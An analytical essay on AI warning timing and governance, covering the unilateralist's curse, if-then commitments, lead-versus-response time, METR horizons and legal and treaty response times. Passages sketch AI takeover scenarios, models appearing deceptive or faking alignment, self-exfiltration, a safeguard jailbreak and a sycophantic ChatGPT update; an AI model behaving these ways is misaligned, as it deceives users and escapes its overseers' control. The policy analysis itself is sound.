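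An agreement between states to halt would have the widest reach and be the hardest to get. Governments would have to sign it, many would need their legislatures to ratify it, and all would want a way to detect violations. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends that states agree now on the conditions under which they would stop. It warns that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training. It also argues that once the most powerful nations have signed, each will have an interest in verifying that the others comply. One reader asked, "How, exactly?" The question is fair, because a state may want to verify a rival's compliance but have no way to do it.

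Readers of the 2022 post had already argued over the nuclear precedent. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and supporters of non-proliferation would have preferred to stop at least four of them. A similar result with AGI would leave four unwanted parties running one. The author replied that eight of the nine had never used their weapons. But a country can own a bomb without using it, whereas an uncontrollable AGI becomes dangerous when somebody switches it on.

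### When one person can act for everyone

If any of several people can issue a public warning, a harmful warning may go out even when all of them are sensible and mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone, and takes it if it seems good on balance. Because their estimates differ, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group, and a harmful step will be taken if that member overrates it enough.

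Let V be the true value of the step, and let each person's estimate be V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, each person wrongly thinks the step worthwhile with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is about as big as a typical error. One person deciding alone wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

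The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent. Suppose a halt would do good (V = +1) and five governments must all agree to it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues include such vetoes in the curse, citing treaties and the UN Security Council as examples. The curse may therefore make a group too likely to issue a bad warning and also too likely to block a good treaty.

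There are several ways to avoid this problem. People can pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and require a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, a person who alone is able to act should go ahead on any positive estimate, but one of four people able to act should wait for an estimate of at least 1. People can also vote and respect the result. With the figures above, a majority vote among five people would be wrong only about 3% of the time, whether the question was a harmful warning or a beneficial halt. Before the Asilomar conference, American microbiologists got a similar benefit by agreeing to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held from mid-1974 until the conference in February 1975.

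A case from nuclear physics comes closer to an alarm about short timelines. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later came to think that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. People who warn that a rival is close to AGI run the same risk of starting a race.

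Even so, the curse is probably weaker for public warnings about AI than these numbers suggest. People who read the same papers and forums tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same one, ten people would be no more likely to issue a bad warning than one person, though a vote wouldn't help them either. One warning is also seldom enough. The 2022 post came from one person acting alone, and EA's leaders did not pull any alarm.

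People may also hold back too much already, as most of the students in the smoke-filled room did. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their advice would make matters worse in a group with a strong bias against acting alone. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more broadly, and observes that people like to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The curse seems a better reason for caution in a large funder or a government, whose decision can change a lot by itself, than in a researcher deciding whether to speak.

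### Levels of alert

One reader of the retracted post urged its author to keep thinking about who should be able to pull an alarm and what people should do when it is pulled, but to work with collaborators and have somebody else pull it next time. The reader also suspected there should be "various levels of alert".

Alarm levels would have helped in 2022. The author was a little over 30% confident and asked for a complete switch. Another reader put the chance at about 10%. That reader thought even this was enough for researchers who advance AI to change what they were doing, but that EA organisations should still focus mostly on longer timescales. The two might have agreed on a middle level.

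Each level needs its own action. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a scheme that OpenAI was then using. The company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if the rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place. If the rating was still high, the company could develop the model further but not release it, and if it was still critical, development had to stop.

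Levels also have drawbacks. People can argue about every boundary between them, and declaring the top level may have such serious consequences that nobody dares to do it. A middle level that lasts for years can start to feel normal.

### Settling the action beforehand

Karnofsky, whom the 2022 author had suggested as the person to pull the alarm, later helped develop a different approach, called if-then commitments, and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's introduction to it. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model can do X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

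In Karnofsky's main example, a model could advise someone who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even determined people from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Because tests can't locate the threshold exactly, the developer should act when the results suggest that it is near.

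This supplies much of what the 2022 post lacked. The people who run the tests sound the alarm, the developer has to respond, and everyone can read the instructions in advance. People can also support the commitment without agreeing on timelines. Someone who expects the capability next year will think the commitment will bring in important protections soon, and someone who expects it in fifty years will think the commitment requires little more than running the tests.

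The Carnegie Endowment sets out many of the approach's limits. It doesn't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, or dangers that nobody foresaw. If AI advances quickly, the commitments may not improve fast enough. Voluntary promises are unlikely to keep companies from racing for large profits, so Karnofsky wanted regulation to follow, and probably international coordination. In the meantime, a company could include an escape clause that releases it if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. The clause is prudent for the company, but the promise may then lapse when it is most needed.

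A reader of the treaty proposal objected more bluntly: "So race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The objection applies to companies too. An if-then commitment does allow everything short of the threshold, and whether that is acceptable depends on how well anyone can measure how close the threshold is.

Anthropic has tried the idea for longest, having published the first version of its policy in September 2023. GovAI counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it reached the next level of capability before it had adequate protections. When Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, it published a fairly candid review of how it had gone (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported that the commitments had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, which it switched on for relevant models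 in May 2025. But it had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.

One reason was that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic adopted the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

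The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to admit this openly than to break them quietly later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A critic in the discussion of that post replied that the original policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic's employees had never described it in conversation as depending on what other companies did.

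Both accounts may well be accurate, and together they point to a weakness in any commitment that its maker can rewrite. The maker could change it just when it is supposed to take effect. An outside body with the power to enforce the commitment would make that harder.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people act as though they had made if-then commitments years ago. It suggests that in 2020 they might have promised to pause if AI seemed deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, so the pause is already due. The exercise is useful for anyone who says they would stop at some future sign, because they can ask which signs they would have named in 2020. It is unlikely to persuade a company that made no such promise, since the company can reply that it would have chosen different signs.

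## How early must a warning come?

A developer that promises to stop at a threshold is assuming that stopping will still help by then. Every warning depends on the same assumption. A warning can avert a catastrophe only if its lead time, which runs from the warning to the last moment at which a response can work, is longer than the response time, which runs from the warning until an effective response is in force:

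lead time > response time.

A sign can be clear, known to everyone and tied to an agreed action, and still come six months too late for that action to help. People easily lose sight of this when they discuss what sign would finally be convincing.

### Available and required escape time

Fire engineers design buildings around the same comparison. In CFPA Europe's *CFPA E Guideline No 19* (2009), a guide from an association of fire-protection bodies, the available safe egress time is the calculated time between ignition and the moment when conditions in a particular space pass the limits of what people can tolerate. Against this, engineers set the required safe escape time, which also starts at ignition and ends when the occupants reach safety. *Developments in Tenability and Escape Time Assessment for Evacuation Modelling Simulations* divides the escape into stages: detecting the fire, warning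 the occupants, a delay before they move, and travel. The design is acceptable if

available time > detection + warning + delay + travel.

*Fire-safety engineering*, a technical report from the international standards body ISO, also recommends a margin of safety between the two sides.

Designers usually concentrate on travel time, although the delay before people move is often longer. *Decoding Hospital Evacuation Drills* describes eight drills in which travel took a quarter to a third of the total time. The delay averaged nearly three minutes, and staff spent the largest part of it waiting for people, equipment or clearances. Wards with sicker patients took longer to start moving, even though they had more staff per patient, because they had more devices to shut down safely.

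Each stage has a rough counterpart in AI.

| In a fire | With AI |
|---|---|
| Ignition | A developer starts work that will lead to a dangerous system |
| Detection | Somebody, probably inside the company, notices the dangerous ability |
| Warning | The people who could respond find out |
| Delay before moving | They argue about what it means and decide what to do |
| Travel | They carry out the decision, for instance by halting training runs and checking that rivals have halted too |
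| Conditions become intolerable | The point of no return |

The two versions are equivalent, because subtracting the detection and warning times from both sides of the fire engineer's inequality leaves lead time on the left and response time on the right. The longer version is useful because two of its four stages are over before the public hears anything. A better test for dangerous abilities shortens detection but does not speed up a legislature that needs a year to decide.

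The comparison with fire is weaker in two ways. Engineers can calculate the available time because they know how fires grow and how much heat and smoke people can survive, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. A warning about AGI also shortens the available time if it starts a race, while a fire alarm doesn't make a fire burn faster.

### The point of no return

In a fire, time runs out when people can no longer escape, which may be long before the roof falls in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, makes a similar point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). People with short timelines avoid career plans that take long to pay off, since AI may have taken over by then. Kokotajlo thinks they should plan around the date after which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk, which might come years before any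 AI holds political power.

In one of his three examples, a company has a superhuman AI that is still confined, and nobody knows how to align it (make it want what its makers want). Other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The eventual takeover might last years, but nobody can prevent it any more.

In a second scenario, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe, and they earn so much money that politicians can't slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but its persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the community of people who worry about AI has itself broken up.

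A visitor to any of these worlds might see nothing wrong. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about existential risks in general and recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the disaster.

The date also depends on who has to act. Kokotajlo defines it for people already working to reduce AI risk. A safety researcher may run out of options while a government could still seize a data centre, so a warning that comes too late for the researcher can still be early enough for the government.

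Signs that would convince nearly everyone tend to come too late to act on. One sceptical researcher, when asked what would change their mind, said an AI taking control of a data centre. An AI able to do that could probably do a good deal else, and might have acted already. The same is true of a model caught copying itself out of its developer's computers.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the speed of progress matters. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a capability doubles every d months, and the alarm sounds when it has reached a fraction f of the dangerous level. The number of doublings still to come is log₂(1/f), so

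lead time = d × log₂(1/f).

If d is 4 and the alarm sounds at one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain and the lead time is 12 months. For a response that takes R months to arrive in time, f can be no larger than

f = 2^(−R/d).

An 18-month response therefore needs an alarm at about 1/23 of the dangerous level, or at 1/512 if d falls to 2. Halving the doubling time squares the fraction, so a modest change in the pace of progress makes a demanding requirement almost impossible to meet. An ability at 1/23 of the dangerous level might already look impressive, but most people would see one at 1/512 as a toy.

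The formula assumes that d stays the same while people respond. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, starting at four months, three doublings take just under 10 months rather than 12. The doubling times also add up to a finite total, 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months, so an alarm today would leave less than 20 months no matter how high the dangerous level was. Real progress would presumably run into some limit, such as the supply of chips, before doublings became instantaneous, but a response that takes two years could come too late well before doublings got that fast.

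As technology accelerates, people and institutions won't speed up to match, so more will change in the time they take to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

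### METR's doubling times

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of d. Its researchers time paid human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes much faster than the experts did.

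METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend starts. The formula gives a quite different requirement for each.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Lead time from one eighth of the dangerous level | Level at which an 18-month response needs its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 months | 1/7 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 13 months | 1/18 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9 months | 1/71 |

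The interval around the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, and that range alone moves the required level from 1/35 to 1/11. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

To convert the fractions to hours, suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches a month of human work, or 167 hours, though nobody has shown that danger begins there. On the 89-day trend, an alarm that left 18 months to respond would have been due when the horizon reached about 2 hours and 20 minutes. METR put OpenAI's o3 at two hours and GPT-5 at about three and a half, so the horizon would have passed that point in mid-2025. On the 196-day trend, the alarm would be due at 24 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons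 of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice, added in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks, so METR couldn't use those tasks to tell reliably when a model had reached 24 hours.

### What task length leaves out

One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), complains that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a computer, while most real jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened last month. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and the same researcher put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

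A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need hundreds of varied tasks of each length to measure reliability that high. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do twice as much of a job. If the AI needs human help half as often but fails in more complicated ways, each intervention may take longer.

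The doubling time has held up better under checking than the horizons have. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With d at four months, an error of that size in f changes the lead time by nearly five months. If the same error applies to both the dangerous level and the current level, it cancels out, because f is the ratio of the two. It doesn't cancel if somebody defines the dangerous level by real-world work but takes the current level from METR's chart.

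Each doubling of the time horizon may not be as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the trend look faster than it will be from here. If so, lead times would be longer.

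Data from inside the companies also suggest that AI does worse on real work than on tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with extrapolations of METR's chart. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam concludes that forecasters should predict later dates.

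This is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. It is less reassuring about danger, which might not require ordinary work. An AI that breaks into computer systems has a clear goal and quick feedback, much as in METR's tasks. Developing a better AI is messier. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the second half of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The level at which an alarm should sound therefore depends on the danger, and a single d won't work for all dangers.

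### The delay before outsiders learn

The formula starts counting when the alarm sounds. If it sounds inside a company, everyone else starts later, and the lead time for them is

d × log₂(1/f) − s,

where s is the delay before they find out.

Some delay is routine. A METR evaluation typically takes one or two weeks at least, and METR warns that it doesn't cover every notable release. The larger delay concerns models that companies haven't released at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that somebody who looked only at public models could reasonably have thought that progress was continuing at its old rate, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with the internal models included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again.)

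That acceleration became public in November 2026, after a small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

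Anthropic had known much of this for months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company published in August with the private version of the same report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but was more likely to be lower. METR later calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Outsiders had some warning in September, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for a slowdown because of AI's growing part in building AI. But they had to wait about three months for the numbers, and they still don't have all of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators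 had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

A three-month delay cuts the 12 months in the worked example to 9. If d is 2, the alarm at one eighth gives only 6 months, and the same delay cuts that to 3. To leave 18 months for a response after the delay, the company would have to notice the danger at about 1/38 of the dangerous level if d is 4, and at about 1/1,450 if d is 2. Companies may have good reasons for secrecy, but the same period of secrecy does more damage when progress is faster.

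METR's finding also makes a halved d more plausible. METR measured benchmark scores rather than task length, but if the speed-up carried over, a doubling time of four months would become two. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, redid their forecasts within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at under 4%.

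These forecasts could be wrong in the other direction, and Naam thinks they are. Still, anyone who had planned around the August forecast lost a year or more of expected lead time in under three months. A planner who needs 18 months can't safely wait until the forecast is down to 18 months, because the next revision may halve it.

### When a late warning still helps

A late warning can still be useful. The inequality treats the outcome as all or nothing, but much harm builds up over time. If AI-assisted fraud costs people money every month until regulators act, a warning that comes a year late means a year of losses, but it still lets regulators prevent later ones. However, slow harm leaves time to act only if people keep the ability to respond. In Kokotajlo's example of AI spreading through the economy, the damage is gradual, but the political chance to prevent it disappears early.

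Preparation can speed up the response enough to make a late warning useful. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators of nuclear plants to estimate, before any accident, how long it would take to evacuate the public after a serious one. In the hospital drills, staff lost much of their time waiting for people, equipment and clearances, some of which a hospital can arrange beforehand. A government that already had emergency powers in law would also save time.

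A faster response could allow a much later alarm. If the ability doubles every two months (d = 2), a response that takes 18 months needs an alarm at 1/512 of the dangerous level, while one that takes three months needs it at about a third of that level. It may be impossible to detect a dangerous ability as early as 1/512, so speeding up the response is probably more useful than trying to detect the ability earlier. But the faster response would have to cover rival developers too.

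Even a partial response can leave more time for a full one. In the original example, d is 4 and the lead time is 12 months, too short for an 18-month response. If a stopgap measure takes effect after three months and halves the pace of progress, the remaining two and a quarter doublings take 18 months instead of 9. The total lead time becomes 21 months, enough for the full response. A temporary limit on the size of training runs might slow progress in this way, if developers couldn't easily get round it.

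Local disasters are another exception. Fire engineers calculate the available time for a particular space, so a fire that has made one room deadly may still leave people elsewhere in the building plenty of time to escape. Similarly, if an AI system gets out of control at one company and the company cuts it off, the warning has come too late for that company but in time for the others. This exception applies only if the disaster stays local. Thousands of businesses may be running copies of the same model, with the same faults, and an AI that can copy itself to other computers can spread beyond the company where it started.

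Loss of control could also be so gradual that there is no single moment to warn of. Kokotajlo raises this possibility at the end of his post and adds that the loss may have begun years ago. Suppose people lose a fifth of their remaining influence over AI each year. After three years they have about half of it left, and no year looks very different from the one before. A warning would then never be completely too late, but it would be less useful the later it came, and events would never force anyone to give it. People could agree beforehand on some measurable line, such as the share of a company's research decisions that no human reviews. Any such line would be partly arbitrary, and on the day society crossed it, a sceptic could truthfully say that little had changed since the day before.

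## How long does a response take?

Responses to dangerous AI can take anywhere from a day to more than a decade. The quickest withdraw a product from its users, and the slowest are measures that could bind every developer in the world. Whether a warning comes early enough depends heavily on which response is needed.

### Withdrawing a model

A company can withdraw its own model in days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it began restoring the previous version on 28 April and needed about 24 hours to finish. The rollback was easy because OpenAI had the previous version ready and needed nobody's consent. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its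 other tests looked good. The response took longer than four days if counted from the testers' remarks.

Withdrawing a model stops customers from using it, but the company's staff can still use it to build the next one. Withdrawal is therefore an adequate response to a chatbot that flatters its users, but not to a danger that arises inside the company.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A government can also act within a day if it has a power that covers the case or can be stretched to cover it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It cut off everyone because it can't check its users' nationality at scale, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s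 AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

The trigger was fairly small. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market posed the same risk, and that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

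Commerce sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed an export licence. Such letters usually concern dealings with particular parties who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, the power was old but nobody had used it so broadly, and Lawfare called this the first enforcement of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The action may have been unlawful. Putting the models on Commerce's list of controlled items might have been a better tool, but according to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably could not have done so, because a year earlier, in May 2025, the government had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights (the numbers that make up a model).

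Two weeks after the order, Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so most users were without them for 18 days.

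The Commerce order is weak evidence that a government can halt dangerous AI overnight. It went to a single American company, Anthropic, which obeyed, and it restricted who could use two models but did not forbid Anthropic to train a third. A halt would have to cover several companies at once, some of them abroad, and last much longer than 18 days. A longer restriction would also give a company more reason to fight in court, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the legal questions were serious.

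The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes that dispute and criticizes the June order for involving even less process than the voluntary scheme it overrode. Officials might have moved more slowly against a company they liked. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that a different administration might have done the same.

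The speed also depends on when one starts counting. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. An executive order followed on 2 June, the export order ten days later, and a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models in early August. The export order therefore came about two months after the announcement, and the framework about four. Conner notes that, as of October, the government still hadn't published the framework.

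### Passing a law

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a broad law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, though hardly any of it applied at first. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, started in February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models started that August, but the Commission couldn't fine those makers until August 2026.

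ChatGPT came out 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add some. Most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to as late as August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. This was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. December 2027 is more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

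The United States has no comparable federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The House then referred the bill to committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending. Even bills that clear committee may not get a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

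By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

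The SAFE AI Act has moved quickly so far. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November promising "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

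The president could not have signed the draft into law, but even if that had happened on the day it appeared, most of it would not have applied until June 2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so they would expect the law to take effect after the system it was meant to control already existed. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will also lapse, so the sponsors of all three will probably have to reintroduce them.

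### Agreements between states

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two days earlier, governments meeting in Geneva had agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two more years to draft a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

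Thirteen years is probably too pessimistic a guide to how long a response to AI would take. Some of the governments in Geneva want to keep the weapons under discussion, and none of them thinks its weapons might destroy its own country. They would have more reason to hurry if a danger threatened everyone. But they would first have to agree that AI was such a danger, and a year is very little time for that.

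The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is one of the most successful environmental treaties. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 countries signed a convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986, countries signed it in September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989.

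The whole process took fourteen and a half years, but the formal negotiations took only nine months. The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the 1990s, and they agreed on a full phase-out in 1990. Supporters of an AI treaty can take some encouragement from this, since governments moved quickly once they were ready and didn't wait for a perfect text. But those governments had advantages that AI negotiators may lack. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and the damage built up slowly enough that a late treaty still did a great deal of good.

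| Response | Trigger | Start | In force | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends two models | US export-control order | 12 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | 1 day |
| OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update | Excessive flattery | 25 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 4 days |
| US voluntary framework | Mythos's hacking ability | April 2026 | Early August 2026 | About 4 months |
| UN framework on AI risks | Secretary-General's call | 23 November 2026 | Requested by November 2027 | 1 year, if countries agree |
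| SAFE AI Act, most measures | AI incidents and expert warnings | 2 December 2026 (draft) | Not before June 2028 | At least 18 months |
| EU AI Act, first bans | Commission's proposal | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk rules | Commission's proposal | April 2021 | August 2026, or December 2027 with the proposed delay | 5 years 3 months, or 6 years 7 months |
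| Montreal Protocol | Warning about CFCs | June 1974 | January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Start of talks | 2013 | Not in force; text due by late 2028 | 13 years so far |

The elapsed times are only roughly comparable, because some are counted from when somebody noticed a danger and others from a formal proposal. A proposal usually comes later, so the figures for laws are, if anything, too short.

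### Deciding and building

Deciding how to respond takes time, and building whatever the decision requires takes more. OpenAI had almost nothing to build when it restored an old model. But the EU, which had decided on its high-risk rules by 2024, was still waiting for technical standards a year later.

A worldwide halt would require building more than any other response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one in detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that many near-frontier models of 2025 had already passed. The coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer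 or makes violations of the agreement harder to detect.

Neither power would trust the other's assurances, so the coalition would need to find the world's AI chips. Its investigators would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, surprise inspections and whistleblower tips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (advanced Nvidia chips, costing about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring.

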